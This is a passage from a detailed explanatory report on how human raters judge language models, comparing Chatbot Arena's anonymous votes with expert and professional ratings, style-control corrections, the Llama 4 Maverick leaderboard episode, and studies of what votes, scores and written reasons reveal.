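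MT-Bench also ranks only six models, while this Arena data covers dozens, so MT-Bench's leader had fewer close rivals. When the researchers left out every Arena comparison involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of two. When they left out the second to fifth models, it took 63. The voters were still anonymous visitors asking whatever they liked, yet 63 votes is not far short of MT-Bench's 92.

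These counts make a fairer comparison than the percentages. Every vote the method removed from the Arena data involved at least one of the two models that changed places, but most of the 57,477 votes compared other models, and including them makes the percentage look smaller. Expert raters may still make a ranking more stable, but the contrast between Arena and MT-Bench is weak evidence that they do.

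### Arena Expert

Arena bases its expert ranking on which prompts are used, not on who votes. It selects prompts for depth of reasoning and specificity, and about 5.5% qualify. An older category for hard prompts, announced in May 2024 (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024, *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*), includes about a third. Arena also sorts its prompts into eight occupational fields, such as law and medicine, and ranks models separately in each.

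The expert ranking can be very different from the general one. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from 1 December 2025, two models that are almost level in the general ranking are far apart on expert prompts.

| Model | General score | Score on expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | 1,545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, Opus should win about 49% of its comparisons with Grok on general prompts and 65% on expert ones. LMArena describes such differences as a model's advantage with expert users, but it infers a voter's expertise from the prompt. A student can paste in a difficult exam question, and a surgeon may ask for a soup recipe. Harder questions could therefore produce the same result with no change in the voters' skill.

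There is some evidence that prompt difficulty affects the results even when raters aren't selected by skill. Showdown, a rival ranking run by the data-labelling company Scale AI, uses votes from people comparing answers inside a chat app. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes between versions of Claude that "think" at length before answering and versions that don't. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts but had little or no advantage on easier ones, although Scale had not selected the voters by skill. Arena Expert shows a similar pattern. Half of the thinking models gained at least 15 points on expert prompts, while the median change for other models was a 9-point loss. But the benefit of thinking on difficult prompts can't explain all the changes in score, since Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without extended thinking and only 52 with it.

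Luck may explain part of that 85-point gain. Arena had added Opus 4.5 to the ranking only five days before the date of the data. If the model had 5,000 votes by then, about 275 would have been on expert prompts, giving a margin of error of roughly ±40 points. Opus also had the largest gain of the 139 models in the analysis, and the largest of many uncertain estimates is usually due partly to chance. The lead over Grok is probably real, because 105 points is a large gap and other recent Claude models also gained, but its size is uncertain.

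Arena could separate the rater's skill from the prompt's difficulty by asking other visitors to judge the answers to expert prompts. It could also check how the people who write expert prompts vote on ordinary questions. Until then, Arena Expert is better evidence about which model suits hard questions than about which model experts prefer. More broadly, *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues from an analysis of Arena's data that a single score often hides how models perform on different types of prompt.

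### Votes from known professions

Showdown comes closer to a test of expertise because Scale knows who its voters are. They work for the company as contributors and get free use of leading models in a chat app, which occasionally invites them to compare two answers. Scale says it verifies each user's country, education, profession, language and age (Gu, 2025, *Introducing SEAL Showdown*). Gu told Bloomberg that voting is voluntary and unpaid (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). The voters are not a cross-section of the public, since Scale reports that 88.6% have a college degree and that their median age is 31.

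Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed 108,176 comparisons in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* to test whether profession affects votes. They used an LLM to sort voters into 12 groups by the latest job title on their résumés. They then compared two statistical models of the votes, one with the voter's profession and one without. Including profession added 209 terms, which would improve the measure of fit by about 209 through chance alone if profession had no effect. The actual improvement was 393, far too much to be chance. It was 305 when the researchers also allowed for the topic of each prompt.

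Accounting for topic therefore removes about half of the excess over chance. The rest is small but probably real. If most votes were between evenly matched models, the figures imply that a voter's profession typically changes a model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points, or 1.5 after allowing for topic. That is close to the shift between experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref, although the two studies used different voters, models and methods.

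Even the remaining 1.5 points may not come from professional judgement, because people in different jobs ask different questions about the same topic, and broad topic labels don't capture those differences. Gu and colleagues found that health professionals asked more about surgery and severe psychiatric disorders, while other people asked more about exercise, sleep and skin conditions. They also found that 50.7% of the questions legal professionals asked about law were highly difficult, as were 61.2% of those medical professionals asked about medicine.

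In a closer look at 32,535 comparisons on coding tasks, the researchers found that software engineers gave all four Claude 4.5 models much higher scores than other users did. Showdown scores models relative to Llama 4 Maverick. A lower opinion of Maverick among engineers would raise every other model's score, so it would not by itself explain why the researchers singled out the Claude 4.5 family. The two groups again had different needs, with engineers asking more about infrastructure and security.

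Showdown also ranks models by region. Gu reports that ChatGPT led in Europe and tied with Claude for first on the other continents, and that Gemini was also tied for first in Africa and Oceania. Those two continents have the fewest users, at 8.6% and 2.1% of the total. Showdown treats models as tied when their margins of error overlap, and groups with fewer votes have wider margins. Gemini may have tied for first there only because there were too few votes to separate it from the leaders.

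An unchanged ranking can also hide differences between groups. Suppose everyone in one pool prefers model A on 60% of prompts, while in a second pool 60% of people always prefer A and the other 40% always prefer B. A wins 60% of comparisons in both pools, so the Bradley–Terry scores are identical, but 40% of the second pool would be better off with B. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that a single quality score can systematically misrepresent such users. They use social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, to design leaderboards that account for differing preferences.

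### Professional writers and Arena's voters

Professional writers' ratings in Surge AI's Hemingway-bench can be roughly compared with anonymous visitors' votes in Arena's creative-writing category. Surge AI's ranking dates from about August 2026 and Arena's from 22 November, but most models don't change after release. The table shows 11 models that appear in both rankings. Arena ranks Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 at high-effort settings, which may differ from the default settings that Surge used.

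| Model | Hemingway-bench (35 entries) | Arena creative writing (425 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 145 |
| Qwen3 Max | 31 | 126 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 32 | 96 |
| Kimi K2 | 33 | 164 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34 | 237 |

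The two rankings put 48 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order. In six of the seven exceptions, the models' margins of error on Hemingway-bench overlap, so the writers had no clear favourite. In the seventh, the writers clearly preferred Gemini 3 Flash to Claude Opus 4.5, while Arena's voters placed the two almost side by side.

The agreement is much weaker among leading models. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a summary by a Chinese technology news site, gives Arena's overall text scores for the week ending 6 September, close to the date of Surge's ranking. Those scores cover all kinds of text, not only creative writing.

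| Model | Hemingway-bench score | Arena overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,118 | 1,507 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,066 | 1,489 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,055 | 1,493 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,046 | 1,498 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,038 | 1,494 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1,014 | 1,499 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 1,002 | 1,480 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 980 | 1,492 |

Claude Fable 5 is first in both columns. The other seven models form 21 pairs, and the two benchmarks rank only 10 of them in the same order, about as many as chance would produce. Arena's voters barely separated these seven models, whose scores span 19 points, compared with 86 on Hemingway-bench. The benchmarks differ most on Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Muse Spark is three points ahead on Arena, but the writers' scores on Hemingway-bench imply they would choose Kimi over it about 62% of the time.

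The writers' skill is only one possible reason the rankings differ. Arena's overall score includes coding and factual questions, where Muse Spark may be stronger, and some of the models ran at different settings. Surge could test whether skill matters by showing a sample of its existing pairs to ordinary readers, since both groups would then be judging the same texts.

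## What do skilled raters notice that casual voters miss?

Skilled raters are better at noticing factual errors, missing information and, in fiction, clichés and weak narration. Casual voters rely more on what they can take in at a glance, such as length, layout, tone and ease of reading. But some of their mistakes come from haste, and a careful person without special training could have avoided them.

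### Skill and time

Suppose a tenant asks two chatbots how to get a deposit back from a landlord. Anyone can see within seconds which answer is longer, tidier and more confident. Checking the deadline for a claim takes a few minutes with a search engine. Noticing that an answer omits an important exception takes some knowledge of housing law, because nothing in the answer points to the omission. A casual voter with more time could check the deadline but would probably still miss the exception.

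Most comparisons of casual and skilled raters mix these two advantages. In Arena's check, the graduate students were slower than typical visitors and probably better educated. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) gave crowdworkers and experts machine-generated answers with deliberate flaws and turned their judgements into Elo scores. When crowdworkers judged accuracy, short, correct answers scored 963 and short answers with several major factual errors scored 955, which means they would choose the correct answer about 51% of the time. The experts were good at finding the factual errors, though they missed some. Both groups had trouble spotting spelling and grammar mistakes.

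When judging helpfulness, however, the experts preferred longer answers more strongly than the crowdworkers did. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) also suggests that untrained people don't always prefer long answers. It compares 50 written reasons from experts with 50 from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers more often cited conciseness and specific details, and they liked short answers even when these might be incomplete. The experts cited completeness about twice as often and cared more about facts.

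The crowdworkers could check an answer's statements against source documents, but a few documents weren't enough for them to judge what the answer had left out. The crowdworkers' reasons came from an earlier project, so the two groups may have been judging different answers.

A confident tone can also mislead raters who don't check the claims. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that people are more likely to believe a claim when the writer states it assertively, and that they may take complex language as a sign of knowledge.

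Raters described as experts may lack these skills. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English language were right 68.5% of the time, and other crowdworkers 69.0%. Local students with expertise in the subject reached 80.8%, although English was not their first language. The researchers suspect the self-described experts didn't realise that "English language" meant linguistics. The students may also have paid more attention, so the gap may not reflect skill alone.

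Researchers could isolate the effect of time by asking the same people to judge some pairs in a few seconds and others at their own pace. None of these studies did that, so the evidence against quick voting is mostly examples.

### Surge's audit of Arena's votes

In an article attacking Arena, Surge AI, which sells expert ratings, gives two examples of voters preferring a wrong answer. In one, a voter chose an answer that said Dorothy speaks a line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City. She says it when she arrives in Oz, as the losing answer stated. In the other, a voter chose an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

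A non-expert could catch either mistake. A commenter in *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, a forum thread opened by jumploops, pointed out that anybody could watch the start of the film or compare the pans with craft paper. The examples are good evidence that some voters don't check, but they provide little evidence about the value of professional skill.

For broader evidence, Surge reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If every vote was a choice between two answers, Surge would disagree with about half of any votes cast at random. The margin of error is about 4 points either way, so by Surge's standard the Arena votes would be indistinguishable from random ones.

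Arena's votes as a whole can't be random. If they were, every model would win about half of its comparisons, but GPT-4 Turbo won 90% of its early comparisons with Mistral 7B. In Arena's own check, graduate students agreed with the voters on 73% to 83% of comparisons.

Much of the difference between Arena's and Surge's results could come from which votes each examined. Arena checked only lopsided pairings, and even experts often disagree when both answers are good. If Surge looked for answers containing factual errors, its sample would also exaggerate how often voters overlook such errors.

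The treatment of ties matters just as much, because Arena's voters have four options. Suppose that both the voters and Surge's reviewers chose the left answer a third of the time, the right answer a third, "tie" a sixth and "both bad" a sixth. They would then disagree on 72% of items by chance, and 52% disagreement would give a kappa of 0.28, slightly higher than the 0.25 between professional designers judging app screens. The 52% figure is therefore consistent with either no agreement beyond chance or about as much agreement as some professionals reach with one another.

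Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes, which models they involved, how it counted ties or how many people reviewed each vote. It also doesn't say whether the reviewers knew which answer had won. Knowing this might have encouraged them to look for faults in the winning answer. Surge doesn't report how often its reviewers agree with one another either, which makes the 52% hard to interpret.

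Some voters may also have wanted something other than accuracy. Arena asks visitors which answer "best fits your needs", and a commenter in the same thread noted that a person might want entertainment or help winning an argument. A vote for a joke is easier to defend on these grounds than a vote for an answer that recommends the wrong cake pan. Another commenter tests the models on niche subjects they know well, but a reply warned that this commenter may not be a typical user.

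### Correcting for length, layout and tone

Arena's main remedy for superficial voting is style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model explains each vote by the strengths of the two models. Style control adds the visible differences between their answers:

ln(odds that A wins) = strength of A − strength of B + c₁ × length difference + c₂ × difference in headings + …

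Other terms cover lists and bold type. A computer estimates the strengths and the c values together from all the votes. If long answers win more often than the models' strengths would predict, c₁ is positive, and a model that wins partly because its answers are long gets a lower strength. The corrected scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting, because the added terms would then be zero.

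LMSYS divides the length difference between two answers by their combined length, (A − B)/(A + B). An answer of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives 0.02. LMSYS then normalises these differences to compare their effects.

The estimated effect was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If LMSYS normalised in the usual way, each figure is the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference, which is roughly the typical difference between two answers. Between equally strong models, an answer longer by that amount would win about 56% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 43 Arena points. A similar difference in lists would raise the chance of winning only to about 51%.

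The table shows how the corrections changed some models' places in August 2024. Several models could share a place.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

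Claude 3 Opus gained eight places when LMSYS corrected for formatting and only two when it corrected for length, although LMSYS calls length the dominant factor. This is partly because long answers usually contain more lists. When LMSYS left length out, the estimated effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 because it then included some of the effect of length.

Quality is just as hard to separate from style. A model that works through a maths problem step by step may write more and also be right more often. Style control would then remove some of the credit it earned for being right. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Until someone runs them, the corrected ranking is an estimate that depends on which features the researchers chose to hold equal. Scale AI also uses style control on Showdown.

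In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the correction to tone. An LLM sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and the researchers added tone and emoji count to the regression.

| Feature of the answer | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
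| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Emojis | −0.004 |

Voters slightly favoured cheerful answers, but length mattered far more. Emojis made almost no difference, which counts against Surge's claim that they are one of the easiest ways to climb the ranking. However, emojis and a cheerful tone often appear together, so the regression may have attributed some of the emojis' appeal to tone.

The effect of tone looks larger in the raw results, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because recent models, which LMArena had noticed were more expressive, also tend to be stronger. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to requests such as "Roast me".

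Surge considers all such corrections futile, saying "you can't patch a broken foundation". Surge is right that a regression can't recover what voters never noticed. If two models' answers are equally long and cheerful but one model's contain made-up facts, style control will not lower that model's score. But corrections can still help if votes reflect a mixture of quality and a measurable bias, and the early results for GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral suggest that they do.

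The opposite objection is that style control removes too much. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, so a cook who votes for them is judging usefulness. The uncorrected ranking may suit people who will read a chatbot's answers in their original format, while the corrected one is more useful to a company that will set its own format and mainly wants good content.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick shows how much a company can gain by tuning a model to voters' tastes. Meta's release announcement in April 2025, quoted by Willison, cited an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the site, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), but it wasn't the one that people could download. When Arena tested the standard version, it came 32nd.

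LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. Surge AI gives the example of a user who asked what time it was and received a list of options in bold type, with emojis but no direct answer.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta had also included "Experimental" in the model's name on the site, but it did not warn that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. When The Verge asked about it, Meta replied that it experimented with many versions.

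Style control lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth. If length and formatting had been its only advantages, correcting for them would probably have moved it much closer to 32nd. Tone may explain some of the remaining gap, since this version lost places when LMArena controlled for style and sentiment together. Meta's tuning may also have made it better at conversation. Many models had similar scores, so the difference in rank makes the gap look larger than it was.

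The standard version ranks 15th of the 101 models that Epoch AI was tracking when it was released, so it was not a weak model for its time. The ranking, on Epoch's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, uses an index that combines many benchmarks.

### Creative writing

The clearest evidence that training changes what readers prefer comes from a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who showed human and AI imitations of famous authors to 28 trained writers and 516 general readers. The trained writers agreed with one another more than the general readers did, and they preferred different texts.

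| Judgement | Type of AI text | Trained writers choosing the AI | General readers choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | Prompted model | 27% | 57% |
| Closeness to the author's style | Prompted model | 29% | 51% |
| Writing quality | Model trained further on the author's books | 58% | 70% |
| Closeness to the author's style | Model trained further on the author's books | 74% | 80% |

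The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the study's odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger. If the AI text is chosen 58% of the time, the odds are 1.38 for the AI and 0.72 for the human, and the study divides the first by the second to get about 1.9. The six- to eight-fold preference for human writing that the study reports therefore means that trained writers chose the human text a little over 70% of the time.

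When models were only prompted, expert and general readers picked different winners on writing quality. After further training on an author's books, the AI won with both groups, but general readers still favoured it by more.

Both groups had to justify every choice in writing, and the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Skill is therefore a more likely explanation than inattention, but the study doesn't rule out that one group spent longer on each comparison. Two excerpts can total 900 words, which take nearly four minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

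The readers' reasons help explain the difference. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed explanations from the same 28 writers and a group of 131 lay readers. The lay readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. The trained writers' explanations averaged 126 words, compared with 79 for the lay readers, and more often quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' motives and what an image added to the passage.

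In one pair of excerpts, a trained writer liked a narrator's internet slang because it revealed a self-mocking character. A lay reader found the same excerpt hard to follow and chose the plainer one. Both noticed the unusual voice, but the writer valued it more than clarity.

Trained writers also seem to react to the habits of AI prose. Detection software flagged 97% of the prompted models' excerpts as AI-written, but 3% of those from models trained on the author's books. With prompted models, the more machine-like the software rated an excerpt, the less the trained writers liked it. General readers were much less sensitive to this. Clichés accounted for 16% of the link between the software's rating and the writers' choices, and adding two other features of style raised this to 25%, so most of what the writers disliked remains unidentified.

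Despite their training, the writers could still be swayed by smooth prose. In later interviews, 21 of them discussed AI excerpts that they or other judges had preferred to human ones. One admitted looking "primarily for just readability" and worried about passing over more original work. The 28 judges had also written the human excerpts, though none judged their own, so they may have favoured prose by people with similar training.

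The size of the remaining gap between the groups is less certain. Chakrabarty and Dhillon took the majority verdict on each of 90 pairs and found no significant difference in the two groups' preference for the further-trained AI. The larger study, which counted individual judgements, found a significant difference. It also cites a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones, which is close to the preference for prompted models among the study's own general readers.

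Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for a similar divide in five existing datasets with 101 readers and 1,471 stories. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. They then trained a statistical model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and grouped the readers by the features that mattered most. One group, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion.

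This fits the difference in the written reasons, but the experts and lay readers read different stories. Each dataset also used only one kind of reader, such as business students or literary critics, and had its own scoring system. Some of the difference between expert and lay readers may therefore come from differences between the datasets.

Casual readers can also respond to more than surface features. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) pairs stories from a Reddit writing forum and treats the one with more upvotes as the winner. The winner was longer in 65% of pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter winners were balanced. Upvotes still tended to favour introspection, emotional resonance and shifts of tone. The researchers also read 50 pairs themselves and found that winning stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while many losing ones were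 dry or confusing. The forum's readers had chosen to visit a site for fiction, so they may have been more interested in stories than a typical Arena visitor.

### Code and visual design

Anyone can run a small program and see whether its buttons work. A software engineer can also read the code and notice that it exposes passwords or will be hard to maintain. This should give engineers an advantage as raters. On Scale's Showdown, engineers scored Claude's models higher than other users did, but they had also asked different questions, so we can't tell from the scores what they noticed. Researchers could test this directly by giving engineers and other users the same programs, some with hidden faults, and letting them run the code.

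Professional raters may have less of an advantage in visual design because they often differ in taste, as the designers who compared app screens did. An ordinary user who disagrees with one of them hasn't necessarily missed anything. Those designers agreed more about forms, so forms would be a good place to look for faults that designers see and others overlook.

### When ordinary readers judge well

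Experts and lay readers sometimes prefer the same answers. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and general users rated LLMs' answers above therapists' answers on every quality they judged, including clarity, encouragement and respect. This agreement doesn't show that the advice would work, and the researchers note that people remained unsure whether it would.

Experts can tell whether an explanation is correct, but lay readers are better judges of whether it makes sense to a beginner. In *ExPerT* (2026), 16 people rated answers to their own questions about chemistry, computer science or business. They gave an average of 4.01 out of 5 to answers tailored to their self-reported expertise and 3.59 to answers that weren't. An expert rating those answers would have had to guess how much each person already knew.

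Fiction for a general audience is a similar case. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider their college-educated general readers closer to the book-buying public than their trained writers. A publisher who wants to know which excerpt customers would enjoy should give those readers' choices more weight, even if a writing teacher would mark down the excerpt they prefer.

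## What can be read from a vote, a score or a written reason?

A vote shows which answer a person preferred, but not why. Grades, separate scores and written reasons give outsiders more to check, although even experts' own criteria only partly explain their choices. Raters sometimes disagree because one of them missed something and sometimes because they want different things, and most benchmarks publish too little for outsiders to tell which.

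### Five records of one comparison

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about an 18-month-old with watery diarrhoea. One answer recommends rehydration solution and zinc. The other recommends rehydration solution and a medicine that stops diarrhoea. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, wrote such a pair with two Indian physicians. The first answer follows clinical guidelines and the second follows common local practice. If a rater prefers the second, what outsiders learn depends on whether the rater records a vote, a score or a written reason.

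| Record | Example | What an outsider can infer | What an outsider can check or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare vote | "Second answer" | One person preferred it overall | Only whether other people vote the same way |
| Graded preference | "Much better" | The preference was strong | Whether the rater makes the same choice again |
| Sub-scores | Helpfulness 5, safety 4 | The rater saw no serious risk | The safety score, against medical guidelines |
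| Written reason | "It will stop the diarrhoea quickly" | The rater probably values fast relief | Whether the claim is true and leaves anything out |
| Reason with background | The same reason, from a paediatrician or an untrained parent | Whether the rater is likely to know the guidelines | The credential, and whether similar raters agree |

Thousands of votes without written reasons can rank models, but an outsider can't dispute the reasoning behind any single vote because none is given. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) similarly criticizes win-or-loss results for not showing what made one answer better.

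Grades separate mild disagreements from sharp ones. In MultiPref, raters say whether the better answer is slightly or significantly better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that on 11% of the pairs, different raters called opposite answers significantly better. Votes alone would not distinguish those pairs from pairs on which raters disagreed only mildly. However, raters may differ on how much better an answer must be to count as "significantly" better.

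Sub-scores, such as the eight that Hemingway-bench collects, can show where an answer succeeded or failed. But raters may form one general impression and score every quality to match it, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found a strong halo effect among people who rated transcripts of other people's conversations.

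Sub-scores can also leave out something that matters to raters. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared case assessments by AMIE, a medical AI from Google, with assessments by the doctors who had written the cases. They preferred AMIE's only 52.7% of the time, yet they then scored AMIE higher on all five criteria, often by a wide margin. For instance, they rated its treatments appropriate in 82.3% of cases and the case writers' in 54.0%. These leads barely showed in the preferences, so the five criteria probably missed something the doctors cared about.

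Consultants, the most senior doctors, preferred AMIE's assessment 36% of the time, while residents, who were still in training, preferred it 67% of the time. The overall figure of 52.7% therefore depends on how many of each took part. The consultants' seniority is a reason to ask what they had noticed, though it doesn't prove they were right.

Others can check the claims in a written reason, but the reason may not be the real cause of the choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 crowdworkers compare AI answers and explain some of their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, that page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. In 91% of these 200 cases, the crowdworker did not object. One crowdworker had chosen a sensible explanation of the name "morning star" for Lucifer, but when the page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, praised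 it as "specific and accurate".

Many people wrote plausible reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Some may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet, since 40% showed some awareness of them, and people couldn't see both answers while writing. Even so, a written reason is better evidence about the answers than about the rater's thinking. Wu suggests having raters set out their criteria before they choose.

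### Do experts' criteria explain their choices?

If a set of criteria covers what experts care about, their scores on those criteria should predict which output they prefer. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) collected both experts' scores and their preferences on long AI-written reports about computer science. They were testing ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores whether a report covers the necessary points, stays on topic, supports its claims with citations and cites relevant sources.

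The researchers recruited five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. For 200 questions, two experts each ranked three reports by overall preference. In a second exercise, the experts scored every report on the four criteria before ranking the reports. Four of them did this for 20 questions near their own field, and all five did it for 25 questions they had written themselves. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, or 90 minutes when the experts also scored the criteria.

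The experts differed widely in how closely their preferences matched their own scores, and no criterion mattered most to all of them. One expert's preferences followed coverage and relevance most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Some also cared about organisation and flow, which the benchmark doesn't score. Hwang and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what makes a good report.

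There is little evidence about any one expert, because each scored only five or ten sets of three reports. Scoring the criteria first may also have encouraged the experts to rank by them, which would make the criteria look more important than they normally are.

The experiment also shows that an overall preference is a poor substitute for a score on one criterion. On questions near the experts' fields, the LLM judge's coverage scores matched the experts' coverage scores in 58.3% of comparisons, but matched their overall preferences in only 25.0%. With preferences alone, the researchers would have greatly underestimated how well the judge measured coverage.

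How often raters agree also depends on which systems a benchmark compares.

| Systems compared | Two experts agree | LLM judge agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| The best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| One strong, one middling and one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The same judge could look useless or excellent depending on which pair of systems its developers chose. The differences between the experts' own rates are less certain. If the researchers sampled the systems evenly, each pair appeared only about 40 times, so a gap of 18 points could be partly chance.

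Ties matter even more, because the 55.0% agreement rate counts it as a disagreement when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit for such cases raises agreement to 82.9%. That can't be quite right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit could produce 82.9%, in which case the experts chose opposite winners on about 17% of comparisons, much less than the 45% counted as disagreements.

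Asking experts to describe their standards may not help much either. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored AI-generated business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Three were researchers in language technology and six worked in IT. Each later filled in a questionnaire about their background, criteria and reasons for the scores they gave some sample proposals. The team used the answers to adjust a small LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, and tested how often it gave a proposal the same score as the expert.

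The model matched the expert's scores 29.4% of the time, averaged over the nine experts, when it had only the expert's background. Adding the criteria lowered the average to 26.3%, and adding the reasons as well lowered it to 24.3%. The criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts.

Lin and colleagues think that experts rely partly on experience and trade-offs they can't put into words. The experts answered the questionnaire after scoring, so they may have described reasons that occurred to them later. When they rescored some proposals after about three months, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same and the rest moved by one point. That result may be unreliable, since the published percentages would fit a sample of only eight scores.

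The experiment is better evidence that experts differ than that their explanations are uninformative, because the small 2024 model may have used the text poorly. On innovativeness, it matched the experts 4.1% of the time, which is worse than picking at random from ten possible scores, so it probably scored consistently too high or too low. A fairer test would be to have a colleague read an expert's criteria and predict that expert's next scores.

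### Error or a difference of view?

Raters may disagree because they make mistakes, which benchmarks should average out. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) offers some support for this in medicine. It analyses 29,511 cases in which physicians, usually two, judged whether an AI answer met a stated criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

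Physicians disagreed on 13.4% of cases where medicine itself is uncertain and on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, which suggests that deep differences about medicine are not the cause. The rate was 28.0% when the question lacked information or was ambiguously worded, so clearer questions might remove some disagreement. But these problems explain only about 3% of the variation, and a physician who fills a gap with a reasonable guess has not quite made a mistake. Most of the disagreement remains unexplained, partly because no physician judged the same case twice.

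Raters may also disagree because they want different things. Zhang and colleagues read samples of pairs on which raters had disagreed, from MultiPref and a similar dataset, HelpSteer2, and looked for likely causes. A disagreement could have several causes.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | 14% | 22% |
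| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

When people want answers of different lengths, more votes measure the split without resolving it, and a majority label hides it.

However, Zhang and colleagues inferred these causes from the texts, and when three of them labelled the same examples, their agreement was only moderate (kappa just under 0.6). Taste and error can also overlap, as when a person prefers the shorter answer but may not have noticed what it left out.

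One way to separate the two is to show raters a fact they may have overlooked and see whether they change their minds. Raghunath and colleagues came close to this. They asked 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore to choose between guideline advice and local practice for a cold, a headache and the toddler's diarrhoea, and 54% chose local practice at least twice. Another 100 people saw the guideline advice with one extra sentence. In the toddler's case, they read that the medicine works quickly but that doctors don't recommend it for children under two. Only 15% of this second group chose local practice at least twice.

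Much of the original preference therefore seems to have come from missing information. But the two groups were made up of different people, and some participants liked the extra sentence because it made the chatbot seem educated. A better experiment would have the same people vote before and after reading the fact, while a control group read an equally long but irrelevant sentence. People who switch only after reading the relevant fact had probably overlooked it, while those who accept the fact and keep their choice probably value something else.

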